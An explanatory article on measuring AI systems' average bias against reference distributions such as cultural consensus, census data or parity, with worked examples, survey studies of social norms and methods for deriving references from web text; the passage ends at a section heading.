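# Measuring a system's average bias against a cultural-consensus reference distribution

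## What average bias is and why it needs a reference

The average bias of an AI system is its systematic departure from a stated distribution of answers, after averaging over the wordings and settings in which people might ask it a question. That distribution is called the reference distribution, or reference, and a system that matches it on average has zero average bias. Researchers measure average bias in language models, image generators and search engines, most often for gender and race. The same calculation works for any question on which people's answers vary, including questions about manners and morals. One possible reference is a cultural consensus, a shared set of answers that accounts for most of the agreement among members of a group. Measuring average bias against a consensus requires data on both the system and the population, and the population data are usually harder to get.

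In an invented example, a town council wants to know whether a chat assistant that advises newcomers has the same standards of politeness as the residents. The assistant, together with its settings, is the *system*. The question of whether a guest should take off their shoes at the door is an *item*. Auditors ask the assistant this question a hundred times in varied wordings and get 90 yeses and 10 noes, so the *response distribution* is (0.9, 0.1). A survey of residents gives the reference, (0.6, 0.4). The *signed difference* on "yes" is the system's share minus the reference share, here +0.3.

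A second item asks whether a dinner guest must arrive exactly on time. The share of "yes" answers is 0.3 for the assistant and 0.5 for the residents, a signed difference of −0.2. Since "yes" is the stricter answer to both questions, the two differences can be averaged. The result is +0.05, so the assistant looks very slightly stricter than the town, even though it is off by an average of 0.25 per item. An average bias figure therefore means little until the auditor has stated which items went into it and whether opposite errors could cancel.

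### Bias as distance from a reference

In ordinary speech, calling something biased is a criticism. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* uses an older, neutral sense, in which bias is any departure from a standard. An estimate that differs from the true population value has statistical bias, and a judgement that departs from a moral norm has moral bias. The same output can be biased by one standard and unbiased by the other.

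*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) illustrates why bias needs a reference with the example of a translation program that exactly reproduces the properties of its training data. The program is unbiased relative to that data, but it may well be biased relative to some societal reference if the data differed from that reference. Inspecting the program more closely would not settle whether it is biased, because the answer depends on which reference is chosen.

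Their definition builds this in. Social bias is the divergence between two sets of associations: those observed between a target concept and several social groups, and the reference associations for the same concept and groups. With a target concept $T$ (say, *scientist*), groups $G_1, \ldots, G_k$ and a reference distribution $p_0$ over the groups, their framework, DivDist, computes bias in three steps:

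$$s = [\mathrm{SoA}(T, G_1), \ldots, \mathrm{SoA}(T, G_k)]$$

$$p = \mathrm{normalize}(s)$$

$$\mathrm{bias}(T, G_1, \ldots, G_k; p_0) = D(p, p_0)$$

SoA stands for strength of association, and its definition depends on the material. For a body of text, the automated version collects three-sentence passages that mention the concept, then counts, for each group, the passages that contain a word from that group's list and no word from any other group's list. Normalising divides each count by the sum of the counts to give shares. The divergence $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The default is the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

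Suppose that 30 passages associate *scientist* with men and 10 with women, so that $p = (0.75, 0.25)$. The bias of these 40 passages is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ against an equal split, 0.3 against a workforce that is 60% male, and zero against a training corpus with the same three-to-one ratio. These references correspond to the kinds that Bommasani and Liang name, which are an ideal, the social status quo, and a technical contrast such as a model's training data.

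The method applies to norms with little change. The categories become the possible answers to an item instead of social groups, and the system's answers are already counts. However, a distance does not show direction, so a bias of 0.3 would look the same if the text had under-represented men by as much. With two possible answers, the $\ell_1$ distance is exactly twice the size of the signed difference, so an auditor can always calculate the distance from the signed differences but cannot recover their signs from the distance alone.

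### The uniform reference hidden in "asymmetry"

Many bias measures mention no reference at all. They define bias as an asymmetry: how much more strongly a concept goes with one group than with another. Writing $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two strengths of association, with $a_1$ the larger, the measure is just $a_1 - a_2$. Bommasani and Liang show that this is their own measure with the reference fixed at an even split:

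$$\left\lVert \left[\tfrac{a_1}{a_1+a_2}, \tfrac{a_2}{a_1+a_2}\right] - \left[\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right] \right\rVert_1 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{a_1 + a_2}$$

The two quantities differ only in scaling by $a_1 + a_2$. The result covers several measures from social science and language processing published between 1972 and 2018. Users of those measures implicitly adopted a uniform reference.

Recent papers still use parity as the reference. The "Parity Gap" in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) is the probability that a model favours one target minus the probability that it favours the other, averaged over contexts, and a score of 0 means parity. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) ask models to fill a blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun and expect a perfectly unbiased model to produce each equally often.

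For a pronoun that refers to a mechanic of unknown gender, an even split is a defensible ideal. For most questions about norms it is an absurd one. Nearly everybody would agree that a guest should not read the host's letters, and a system that gave the same answer nearly every time would score close to the maximum bias against a uniform reference. Here the uniform reference penalises agreement with the population, which is a strong reason to go and find out what the population's answers are. (Which population, and whether its answers deserve that role, is a separate choice.)

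Studies that do use an empirical reference show what it adds. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten language models write story openings about people in 106 occupations, 75 stories per occupation, and inferred each main character's gender from the name. Their summary figure is a mean signed difference:

$$\mathrm{AMPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(P_i^{\mathrm{LLM}} - P_i^{\mathrm{Bench}}\right)$$

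where $P_i$ is the male share in occupation $i$, for the model or for the benchmark. They computed it against US labour statistics and against people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. All ten models came out negative on both, meaning too few men. For GPT-4o the figures were −0.19 and −0.24.

The two figures must differ by the same amount, about 0.054, for all ten models. A mean signed difference equals the model's average minus the reference's average, so changing the reference shifts every model's result equally. It therefore cannot show which of the two references a model resembles more. To test that, Chen and colleagues used a rank correlation between the models' ordering of occupations and each benchmark's ordering. All ten models followed the human ratings more closely than the labour statistics. The models had shifted towards women in nearly every occupation while keeping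 the stereotyped order of jobs.

Researchers can measure a departure from a reference without holding that it should be removed. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar lean in OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes a checkpoint after each training stage. When a prompt left the gender open, the model assumed a woman more often than 2025 US labour statistics would suggest, for all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations. The gap widened with each stage of training after the first. Gadhia et al. describe the statistics as a reference point and deny that models should match them.

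### What an average leaves out

Any one wording may tip the answer for reasons unrelated to the topic, and averaging over contexts removes such effects. It also removes information, as an example from *Bias and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows. Two models each choose between two answers in three contexts, and the reference is (0.5, 0.5). The first model gives the first answer a share of 0.6 every time. The second gives it 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.65. Their average biases are 0.1 and 0, but both models miss the reference by 0.1 on average, which is 20% of the reference share. The second model looks unbiased only because its errors cancel out.

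To separate the two situations, the paper first expresses each share as a proportional excess over the reference share, $s_y(c) = p_y(c)/p^*_y(c) - 1$, for answer $y$ in context $c$. A criterion $J$ then takes the largest positive excess among the possible answers. From this come three quantities:

- *Total risk* is the expected value of $J$ over contexts, $r = \mathbb{E}_c[J(s(c))]$.
- *Prejudice risk* is $J$ applied to the averaged answer, $r^b = J(\mathbb{E}_c[s(c)])$.
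- *Caprice risk* is the remainder, $r^v = r - r^b$.

The later version of the paper calls the last two "bias risk" and "volatility risk", but the original names are harder to confuse with average bias. The calculation for the two models is as follows.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first answer, by context | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.65 |
| $J$, by context | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.3, 0.3 |
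| Total risk | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Averaged share of the first answer | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prejudice risk | 0.2 | 0 |
| Caprice risk | 0 | 0.2 |

Caprice risk cannot be negative. $J$ is convex, so applying it after averaging cannot give more than averaging its values. Dividing by the reference share has the drawback of treating equal rises differently. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as an excess of 0.1, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as 1. This hardly matters with an even split, but with a consensus reference, where some answers are rare, it gives small departures on those answers a great deal of weight.

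Liu and colleagues applied the split to gender and occupation in 12 language models, most of them small and all of them now old. They took sentence templates from 10,000 Wikipedia articles and weighted each by its frequency. Prejudice made up most of the risk. T5 had the highest total risk, 0.870, of which caprice made up 0.001. Every model except ALBERT leaned male. Caprice was small on average, but a few occupations had far more of it than the rest. Because of caprice, ALBERT had more total risk than BERT (0.329 against 0.305) despite having less prejudice risk (0.253 against 0.302).

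When Chen and colleagues gave their story prompt to GPT-2 XL, a model that predates heavy post-training, 82% of its protagonists were men. The newer models leaned toward women on the same prompt, so the change in method alone does not explain the reversal.

The finding that caprice is small deserves more caution because the templates were so similar. The most common was "The [X] said that [Y]", and others differed from it by little more than a verb. Larger changes of setting produce larger effects. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked four models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, first directly and then inside 30 everyday scenarios. When asked directly for a random popular butterfly, one OLMo 3 checkpoint always answered "Monarch", and it still did so in 93% of the scenarios. It gave its favourite random number, 42, in 73% of direct answers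 but only 13% of answers inside the scenarios. Only about a quarter of the strong preferences survived the change of setting. This measure differs from caprice risk because it tracks a single favourite answer and involves no stated reference, but it shows how much can depend on the choice of contexts.

One remedy is to make that choice part of the definition. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) treat a single prompt as one observation and define a model's bias as an expectation over a declared family of tasks, roles, perspectives, sentiments and wordings. They tested how accurately 200 responses per model could estimate the average over the whole family. The typical error was 10.63 percentage points when all 200 came from one template and 1.86 when they were spread at random over 360 templates.

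But not all variation comes from context. In a matched comparison, Gan and colleagues found that answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings, and in 6.3% when the same prompt was run three times. Yang, who co-authored the two-part split, therefore divides total risk into four parts in the thesis *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?* (2025): systematic error, differences between groups, sensitivity to context, and randomness in the output.

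Even a well-sampled average may not describe a fixed leaning. Kumar and colleagues put one extra sentence before their pronoun test, containing a "her" or a "his" that referred to somebody else, such as the mechanic's customer. That pronoun should have been irrelevant to the mechanic's gender, yet it became the best predictor of the models' choices, and the correlation with cultural stereotypes weakened or disappeared. In 19 to 52% of cases, depending on the model, the dependence on context remained after they had accounted for every shift in the individual response shares. An average over those contexts still summarizes them correctly, but reading it as a stable preference that context merely raises or lowers would be a mistake.

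## Deciding what the reference should represent

In the invented town, the council asked residents whether a guest *should* take off their shoes, and 60% said yes, which became the reference for that question. The council could have asked them whether they do take off their shoes, or what they think their neighbours expect, and either question might have given a different figure. Before collecting data, an auditor has to decide what kind of norm the reference represents, whose norm it is, what date it applies to, and which items it covers.

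### What people do, approve of and expect

*The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society*, describes a culture in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, but people bribe them anyway. An auditor looking for "the norm" on bribery there could defend two opposite answers, because the descriptive norm (what people commonly do) is to pay bribes, while the injunctive norm (what people commonly approve or disapprove of) is against paying them.

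People also have beliefs about each other, and these can be wrong. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes two kinds. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs that enough of the group follows a rule. *Normative expectations* are beliefs that enough of the group thinks one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. Both differ from a *personal normative belief*, which is what someone thinks is right. Each of the three needs its own survey question.

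| What the reference represents | Question for residents |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Did you take off your shoes on your last visit to someone's home? |
| Empirical expectation | Out of 100 guests in this town, how many take off their shoes? |
| Personal normative belief | Should a guest take off their shoes? |
| Normative expectation | Out of 100 residents, how many think a guest should? |
| An ideal | None. The auditor has to argue for a distribution. |

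On Bicchieri's account the expectations are part of what a social norm is. A rule $R$ is a social norm in a population $P$ if a large enough part of $P$ knows that the rule applies to a certain type of situation, and prefers to follow it on two conditions:

- they believe that enough of $P$ follows $R$ in such situations;
- they believe that enough of $P$ expects them to follow it, with or without the threat of sanctions.

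A norm in this sense can exist where hardly anyone is seen obeying it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers whom Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help, because accepting help would have obliged them to repay it. An auditor who counted returned favours would have missed the norm of reciprocity that explained this behaviour. A mere convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, requires only the empirical expectation, so an auditor can learn much more about it by observing behaviour.

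### Private and perceived approval in Saudi Arabia

A study of opinions on women working outside the home shows how far these quantities can diverge. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of about 30 in October 2017. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the 29 others. They answered anonymously on their phones, first saying whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home and then guessing how many others in the room agreed. The closest guess won a gift card.

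In all, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%. Nearly three-quarters of the men (72%) underestimated the support in their own session.

A national online survey of about 1,500 young married men in early 2018 gave similar results. There 82% agreed, and 92% of those who guessed at the figure guessed too low, by 25 percentage points on average. Only 4% had a wife who was working outside the home at the time. The norm on this one subject could therefore be 4%, 82% or about 57%, depending on whether the auditor means behaviour, private approval or perceived approval. (The 4% also reflects the jobs on offer and what the wives themselves wanted, so it is a poor guide to anybody's attitudes.)

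The men may have given the answer they thought researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues showed half of the national sample three statements about the labour market, and the other half the same three plus the statement about women. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with, so the researchers couldn't tell which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages implied 80% support, close to the 82% from the direct question.

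Bicchieri mentions an older case with the same pattern. In the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed in Oregon were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

Bicchieri predicts that when people's personal beliefs conflict with normative expectations, they will act on the expectations. The Riyadh experiment supports this. Half of the men, chosen at random, learned how many in their session had agreed. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The study could not detect a difference in employment.

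The right reference depends on what people use the system for. Someone who asks how to avoid giving offence needs to know what others will frown on, which is closer to a normative expectation, while someone who asks what young Saudi men think needs the men's own opinions, the 82%. The auditor should also ask the system the same kind of question that the population was asked. If the audit asks the system "Should women be allowed to work outside the home?" and compares its answers with the men's guesses about each other, the result mixes the system's difference from the men's actual opinions with the men's errors in guessing them.

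### Which population, and when

In Bicchieri's definition, the same rule can be a norm in one population and not in another. Sometimes the user's question names the population. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a voter who wants to know how Californians might vote on a ballot measure. More often the question doesn't name one, and the auditor has to choose among the people who use the system, the people its answers describe, and the people its answers affect.

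Choosing a language or a country is not enough to decide whose views the reference should represent. People in many countries speak English or French, and groups within a country can disagree. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh in 2020 and asked whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Of the women, 69% rejected the idea, compared with 41% of the men. A reference that gave men and women equal weight would put the figure at 55%, which does not describe either group.

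The choice of population also affects audits that use official figures. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the share of men in generated pictures of 75 professions with men's share of the workforce. The excess of men was larger in stereotypically male professions than in stereotypically female ones. For the same pictures, this gap was 17.6 percentage points against US labour data and 11.4 against global data, which is more than a third smaller.

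The date matters more for some kinds of norm than for others. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of Saudi women in the labour force rose by a third, from 17.4% to 23.2%. Approval of women working changed little over a much longer period. Among men aged 18 to 35, it was 79% in the 2010–11 Arab Barometer, a survey of public opinion in Arab countries, and 83% in early 2020, though the two surveys worded the question differently. A reference based on how many Saudi women work would have been out of date within two years, while one based on young men's approval could have lasted a decade.

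An auditor cannot know in advance which sort of item they have, so the reference needs a date as well as a name. "US labour statistics" is too vague. Gadhia and colleagues specify the 2025 annual averages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and list the official category they matched to each of their 15 occupations. ("Scientist", for instance, became "life, physical, and social science occupations".)

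### Which items, and how much each counts

Alkhuzam and colleagues chose their statements to cover several beliefs about working women, and the students' answers were more liberal on some than on others. The students overwhelmingly agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but only 14% of the men and 23% of the women rejected the statement that family life suffers when the mother has a full-time job. The same students would therefore give an audit a liberal reference if it used the first statement and a conservative one if it used the second. A system that gave middling answers to both would look too conservative in the first case and too liberal in the second.

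The students underestimated support for women's right to work, as Bursztyn and colleagues had found, but their estimates of the low support on family life were about right. The gap between private and perceived approval therefore varies by item too, so an auditor cannot measure it on one item and apply it to the rest.

Occupations raise the same problem, though less obviously. Chen and colleagues found too few men in stories about 106 occupations whose median workforce was 47% male. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) also used US labour statistics, but asked models to describe invented workers in 41 occupations. At the median occupation, where about 36% of real workers are women, the models had too few women, by 6.1 percentage points. The prompts and models also differed, so the list of jobs can't be the whole explanation for the opposite results, but it could easily be part of it. *Generating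 the Modal Worker* found that the models exaggerated the existing skew, making male-dominated jobs more male and female-dominated jobs more female. Such a system will underrepresent women on a list full of building trades and overrepresent them on a list full of care work.

Once the auditor has a list, each item needs a weight. In general the average signed difference is

$$\bar d = \sum_{i} w_i\,(p_i - r_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

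where $p_i$ is the system's share on item $i$, $r_i$ the reference share and $w_i$ the weight. The plain average sets all the weights equal, which is itself a choice. In the invented town, the assistant was 0.3 too strict about shoes and 0.2 too lenient about punctuality, for an average of +0.05. If newcomers ask about punctuality three times as often as about shoes, and the weights follow the questions, the average becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 - 0.75 \times 0.2 = -0.075$. The assistant is now slightly too lenient. Weighting by use makes sense when the audit is about what users encounter. Equal weights are easier to defend when nobody has reliable usage data, or when rare questions matter as much as common ones.

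### One system and several references

Suppose that a system describes an engineer as male 80% of the time. The figures below are invented.

| Reference | Male share | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +30 points |
| Labour force | 84% | −4 points |
| What a crowd believes the share to be | 75% | +5 points |

The crowd's figure is an empirical expectation, and here it underestimates the male share of engineers in the labour force by nine points. Depending on the reference, the system has far too many male engineers, slightly too few, or slightly too many. No single share can match all three references. If the developer lowers the system's share from 80% to 75%, it matches the crowd's belief, but its shortfall against the labour force grows from 4 points to 9.

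*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) reports a comparison of this kind for ten language models. The models are an older type that fills in a missing word, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the design is still useful. The researchers took lists of occupations and their gender ratios from the statistics agencies of France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, ranging from 235 occupations for France to 3,325 for the UK. They put each occupation into sentences with a gendered word such as "she" or "the uncle", hid that word, and recorded the probability the model gave to the masculine and feminine versions.

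Each model received two scores for each country it was tested on. The normative score is the percentage of occupations that the model treated as balanced, with each gender at between 45% and 55%. The descriptive score is the percentage that the model put in the same class (mostly female, mostly male or balanced) as the census did. Higher scores mean closer agreement, the reverse of a bias score. Normative scores ranged from 0 to about 19, and descriptive scores from 34 to 49.

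The larger RoBERTa model had a descriptive score of 34.56 on the UK list, but it was right only about mostly female occupations, never about mostly male or balanced ones. It most likely favoured women for nearly every job, which would make it right whenever the job was mostly female. The two French models showed the opposite pattern and were right only about mostly male jobs. A system can therefore agree with the status quo a third of the time without containing any information about it, so an auditor should calculate what giving the same answer for every job would score before interpreting the result.

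Touileb and colleagues also warn against ranking models across countries, because the countries' lists of occupations differ. BERT, one of the English models, had a descriptive score of 35 on the UK list and 43 on the US list, but that does not mean it was closer to American society than to British society.

### The status quo objection

A serious objection to using either a consensus or official statistics as the reference is that both can make a biased system look unbiased. If the crowd believes that three-quarters of engineers are men, a system gets a perfect score by repeating that belief, even if the belief is a prejudice. Labour statistics have the same problem because they partly reflect past exclusion.

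Bicchieri's work strengthens the objection. She writes that people have "an ingrained tendency to move from what is to what ought to be", although the obligation they feel may come only from habit. Some norms help one group exclude another. Others survive even though most people privately dislike them, because each person mistakes everyone else's conformity for agreement. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. A reference built from perceived norms would introduce that mistake into the audit. A system that matched the Saudi men's guesses would lead its users to think their neighbours are more conservative than they are, and the Riyadh experiment suggests that such beliefs affect whether women look for work.

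One reply is that the score is only descriptive, as Gadhia and colleagues say of their own comparison. This is logically correct but a weak safeguard, because once a number has "bias" in its name, developers will try to bring it to zero and buyers will treat zero as a pass.

Reporting a system's bias against several references together stops the auditor from quietly picking the most flattering one. Touileb and colleagues argue for giving both of their scores, and an auditor could list +30, −4 and +5 in one row for the engineer example. But the audit then gives no single answer, so whoever commissioned it has to decide which standard matters for their purpose.

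The critic's ideal needs a defence as much as a consensus does. For engineers, the ideal could be equal shares of men and women, but one could also argue for the shares among engineering graduates or applicants. For race, an equal split between groups of very different sizes would misrepresent the population. The band from 45% to 55% is also a convention, under which an occupation that is 56% female counts as unbalanced. On balance, the objection is decisive against calling a consensus reference neutral, but much weaker against measuring the distance from one. An auditor can answer most of the objection by naming the reference wherever the number appears, as in "five points more male than the crowd's estimate", and dropping the word "unbiased".

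### When a consensus is the wrong standard

For some questions, a consensus reference is the wrong standard however carefully it is labelled, because what people think has no bearing on the right answer. Bicchieri's distinction between social and moral norms gives a rough test. People follow social norms on condition that others do, so "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but "I killed the prisoners because all my fellow soldiers did" is not. If "everyone does it" would not justify an answer, a survey of what everyone does or approves of should not be the standard for it. Bicchieri's hardest case is honour killing, which in some communities has all the features of a social norm, including severe sanctions for families that refuse. An audit that counted a system as biased for condemning such killings more often than the community does would penalise it for giving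 the right answer.

A consensus also cannot settle questions of law or fact. Whether a landlord may turn away an unmarried couple depends on the statute in force, not on landlords' opinions. If someone asks a system what percentage of engineers are men, the correct answer in the invented example is 84, whatever most people believe. And if a population is split into camps with different answers, there may be no consensus to use. An auditor can test for such a split.

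Whether a reference is suitable depends on the task as well as the subject. The labour-force share is a reasonable reference for a system that writes stories about engineers, but not for one that screens applications for engineering jobs. Applicants have a right to equal treatment whatever the make-up of the profession, so a shortlist that is 84% male is no evidence that the system treated them fairly. The auditor would need to compare how the system treats equally qualified men and women.

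## Building the reference from web text

Web text is usually the cheapest material for a reference, and it often goes back years. A council that cannot afford a survey, for example, may still find residents discussing shoes and punctuality on local forums. The auditor then has to work out what fraction of the passages that bear on an item supports each answer. Bommasani and Liang's counting method is a good one to follow because they checked its results against human readers.

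### From pages to shares

Adapted to norms, the procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a corpus (the body of text to count in) whose authors come as close as possible to the population that the reference represents. Record where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recommend these three records after examining C4, a filtered crawl of English pages from April 2019 that developers used to train language models. The website that contributed the most text to C4 was Google's patent archive.
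2. Remove duplicate pages and limit how much any one page can contribute. A text about whelks uses the word in nearly every sentence, however rare it is elsewhere. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus!*, therefore caps a word's count on pages that use it unusually often. In a crawl of British sites, the cap lowered the count for "library" from 375,084 to 277,385, because programming manuals had repeated the word in another sense. A simpler rule is to count each page once per item.
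3. Find the passages that mention the item, using a fixed length such as Bommasani and Liang's three sentences.
4. Classify the answer that each passage supports. Bommasani and Liang's word lists can do this for gender, but for manners a person or a language model has to judge whether the writer approves of the behaviour, disapproves or does neither.
5. Count the passages for each answer and divide by their total. Report how many passages expressed no answer, since a share of 0.8 may rest on 50 usable passages out of 1,000.
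6. Have people classify a random sample by hand, without seeing the automatic labels, and compare the two sets of shares.

For their own hand check, Bommasani and Liang first tested whether people agree with each other. Five researchers from outside the project labelled 40 passages with high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Bommasani and Liang then compared human and automatic counts for eight professions in English Wikipedia. The rank correlation was 0.73 for one-sentence passages and 0.90 for passages of three, four or five sentences.

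The shares could be consistently too high or too low and still produce correlations this strong. The table gives the share of passages that associate each profession with women, converted from the published figures.

| Profession | Human readers | Word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 0% | 13% |
| Businessman | 0% | 16% |
| Soldier | 3% | 14% |
| Pilot | 8% | 24% |
| Librarian | 40% | 23% |
| Dancer | 67% | 54% |
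| Nurse | 87% | 60% |
| Businesswoman | 100% | 95% |

The professions fall in nearly the same order in both columns, but the shares differ by about 15 points per profession. The word lists move most professions towards an even split, probably because a woman mentioned near a carpenter need not be the carpenter. The errors almost cancel over all eight professions, but over the four most male ones they make the reference about 14 points too female. An average signed difference over those four would be off by the same amount.

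The hand-labelled sample can correct the level. Let $a$ be the rate at which the classifier labels a true "yes" passage "yes", and $b$ the rate at which it gives that label to a true "no". If $r$ is the true share of "yes" and $q$ the share that the classifier reports, then

$$q = ar + b(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.2$ and a reported share of 0.62, the corrected share is 0.6. The correction becomes unstable when $a$ and $b$ are close. It also assumes that the error rates hold for the item being corrected, so each important item needs its own hand-labelled passages.

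Auditors should also publish their word lists. Bommasani and Liang's results changed little when they cut each list to three or five random words, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 to the originals. But readers can only catch slips in a list they can see. (Theirs has "femen" where the male list has "males".)

### From associations to stated norms

Counting associations shows which words occur together. "Guest" and "shoes" may often appear in the same passage, but the writer could be describing a habit, recommending it or complaining about it. A reference for an injunctive norm needs the passages in which people express approval or disapproval.

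People state norms outright, but rarely with a number. *MGen* (2025) searched 50.5 million web documents for general statements and kept 4.1 million sentences. More than three-quarters were generalisations without a word such as "most" or "usually", like "guests take off their shoes". An auditor can't tell from a sentence like that whether 55% or 95% of guests comply. To get a percentage, the auditor has to collect statements from many writers and count how many agree.

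In *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that does this with comments from TikTok and Reddit. For TikTok, they began with 720,000 English comments, written between 2019 and 2023 under posts with the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock. A small classifier picked out the comments about culture, with 79% accuracy. A language model then filled in a form for each one, giving the cultural group, the setting and who does what to whom, and got 82% of the fields right. Shi and colleagues grouped comments that described the same behaviour, discarded groups with fewer than five comments, and had a second model summarise each remaining group in one descriptor. Each descriptor has an agreement level, which is the share of comments in its group that agree with it.

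The pipeline produced 11,754 descriptors from TikTok and 11,236 from Reddit. Human annotators checked a random sample of 200 and rated about 94% as traceable and 85% as meaningful. A descriptor is traceable if related information exists somewhere online. Shi and colleagues chose this test over factual accuracy because self-reports are hard to check, so the 94% doesn't measure how many descriptors are true.

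Most agreement levels are too imprecise to use directly as reference shares. In the TikTok test data, 924 of 1,169 descriptors were based on 20 comments or fewer. With ten comments, an agreement level of 0.8 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a half to over nine-tenths. The hashtags also attract people who have just encountered an unfamiliar custom and may not belong to the group they describe. Today's language models would probably fill in the forms more accurately, but the comments would still come from the same people.

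Extraction can also miss many claims. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), between 87% and 89% of the claims that a language model attributed to tweets were actually in them. But in a sample about US elections, the model found only 190 of the 338 claims that human readers had found, even counting partial matches. Missed claims don't distort the estimated share of each answer if the model misses all answers at the same rate. But if people approve in plain words and disapprove through sarcasm, a model that misses sarcasm will overstate approval. Many extracted statements are also not norms. For *Whose Norms?* (2026), researchers discarded 6,868 of 10,875 candidate statements from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia and linked pages, because they were too factual, too vague or otherwise unsuitable.

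Some forums record approval directly. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes how people post about a conflict on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?", and readers reply with verdicts and upvote the ones they agree with. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) compares the highest- and lowest-scoring comments under the same posts and lists norms that might explain the difference in scores. Votes are weaker evidence than separate interviews, because voters can see what others have written.

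An auditor who borrows such data should check how its makers sampled it. *VASTU* (2026) counts a comment as approved if its score is in the top 5% for its community and as not approved if it falls below the 70th percentile. The benchmark contains equal numbers of each, which suits testing whether models can tell them apart, but a reference built from that sample would put approval at 50% in every community.

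### Reporting bias

The librarians described in Wikipedia are mostly men, by both counts in the table above. Bommasani and Liang explain that most of them held high-ranking posts, such as Librarian of Congress, that men have historically filled. The counts therefore describe the text accurately, even though it poorly represents librarians in general.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the name "reporting bias" for this general problem, in which how often people write about something differs from how often it happens. They counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. If these counts matched real frequencies, people would be late 94% of the time. "Murdered" appeared nearly five times as often as "hugged". US motorcycles crashed about 650 times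 as often per mile as planes did, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the distortion to people leaving out what their audience already knows and choosing subjects that interest it. Both habits cause problems for a consensus reference, because the more firmly a population agrees on a norm, the less reason anyone has to state it. For example, people rarely write that a guest should not read the host's letters unless a guest has done so.

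Later work found the same weakness for colours on which people agree. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) compared the colours given to objects in Wikipedia sentences and in photograph labels with human judgements. For objects with one dominant colour, such as snow, the most common colour in Wikipedia matched the human answer in 35.5% of cases, against 80.2% for photograph labels. Wikipedia's most common colour for penguins was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin. Colours are not norms, but an item about norms on which nearly everybody agrees is comparable to an object with one dominant colour.

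Text seems to be better evidence of what is possible than of how common it is. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five text-trained models, all now old. The models almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher". They less consistently favored a nanny tutoring a boy over a boy tutoring a nanny. A reference needs information about how common things are, because it has to distinguish a share of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

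An auditor can recognise reporting bias when the text mentions violations of a norm more often than compliance, or when the most obvious norms yield the fewest passages. The auditor can gauge how severe the bias is by also counting a few items whose true frequencies are known. Collecting more text will not help, because the extra text has the same slant. In an evaluation that Gordon and Van Durme describe, judges found claims more acceptable if a program had extracted them at least twice rather than once, but further repetition made no difference.

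Counting sentences that reveal an expectation can help. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep daily, and "she kept her shoes on, but nobody minded" implies that somebody might have. Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to sort everyday events into frequency categories without relying on raw counts. Another option is to count reactions instead of events. Web text may over-report guests who keep their shoes on, but the split among people who respond to one such report could still be informative. Neither method fully solves the problem, and Gordon and Van Durme offer no general solution.

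### Who writes, and what the filters remove

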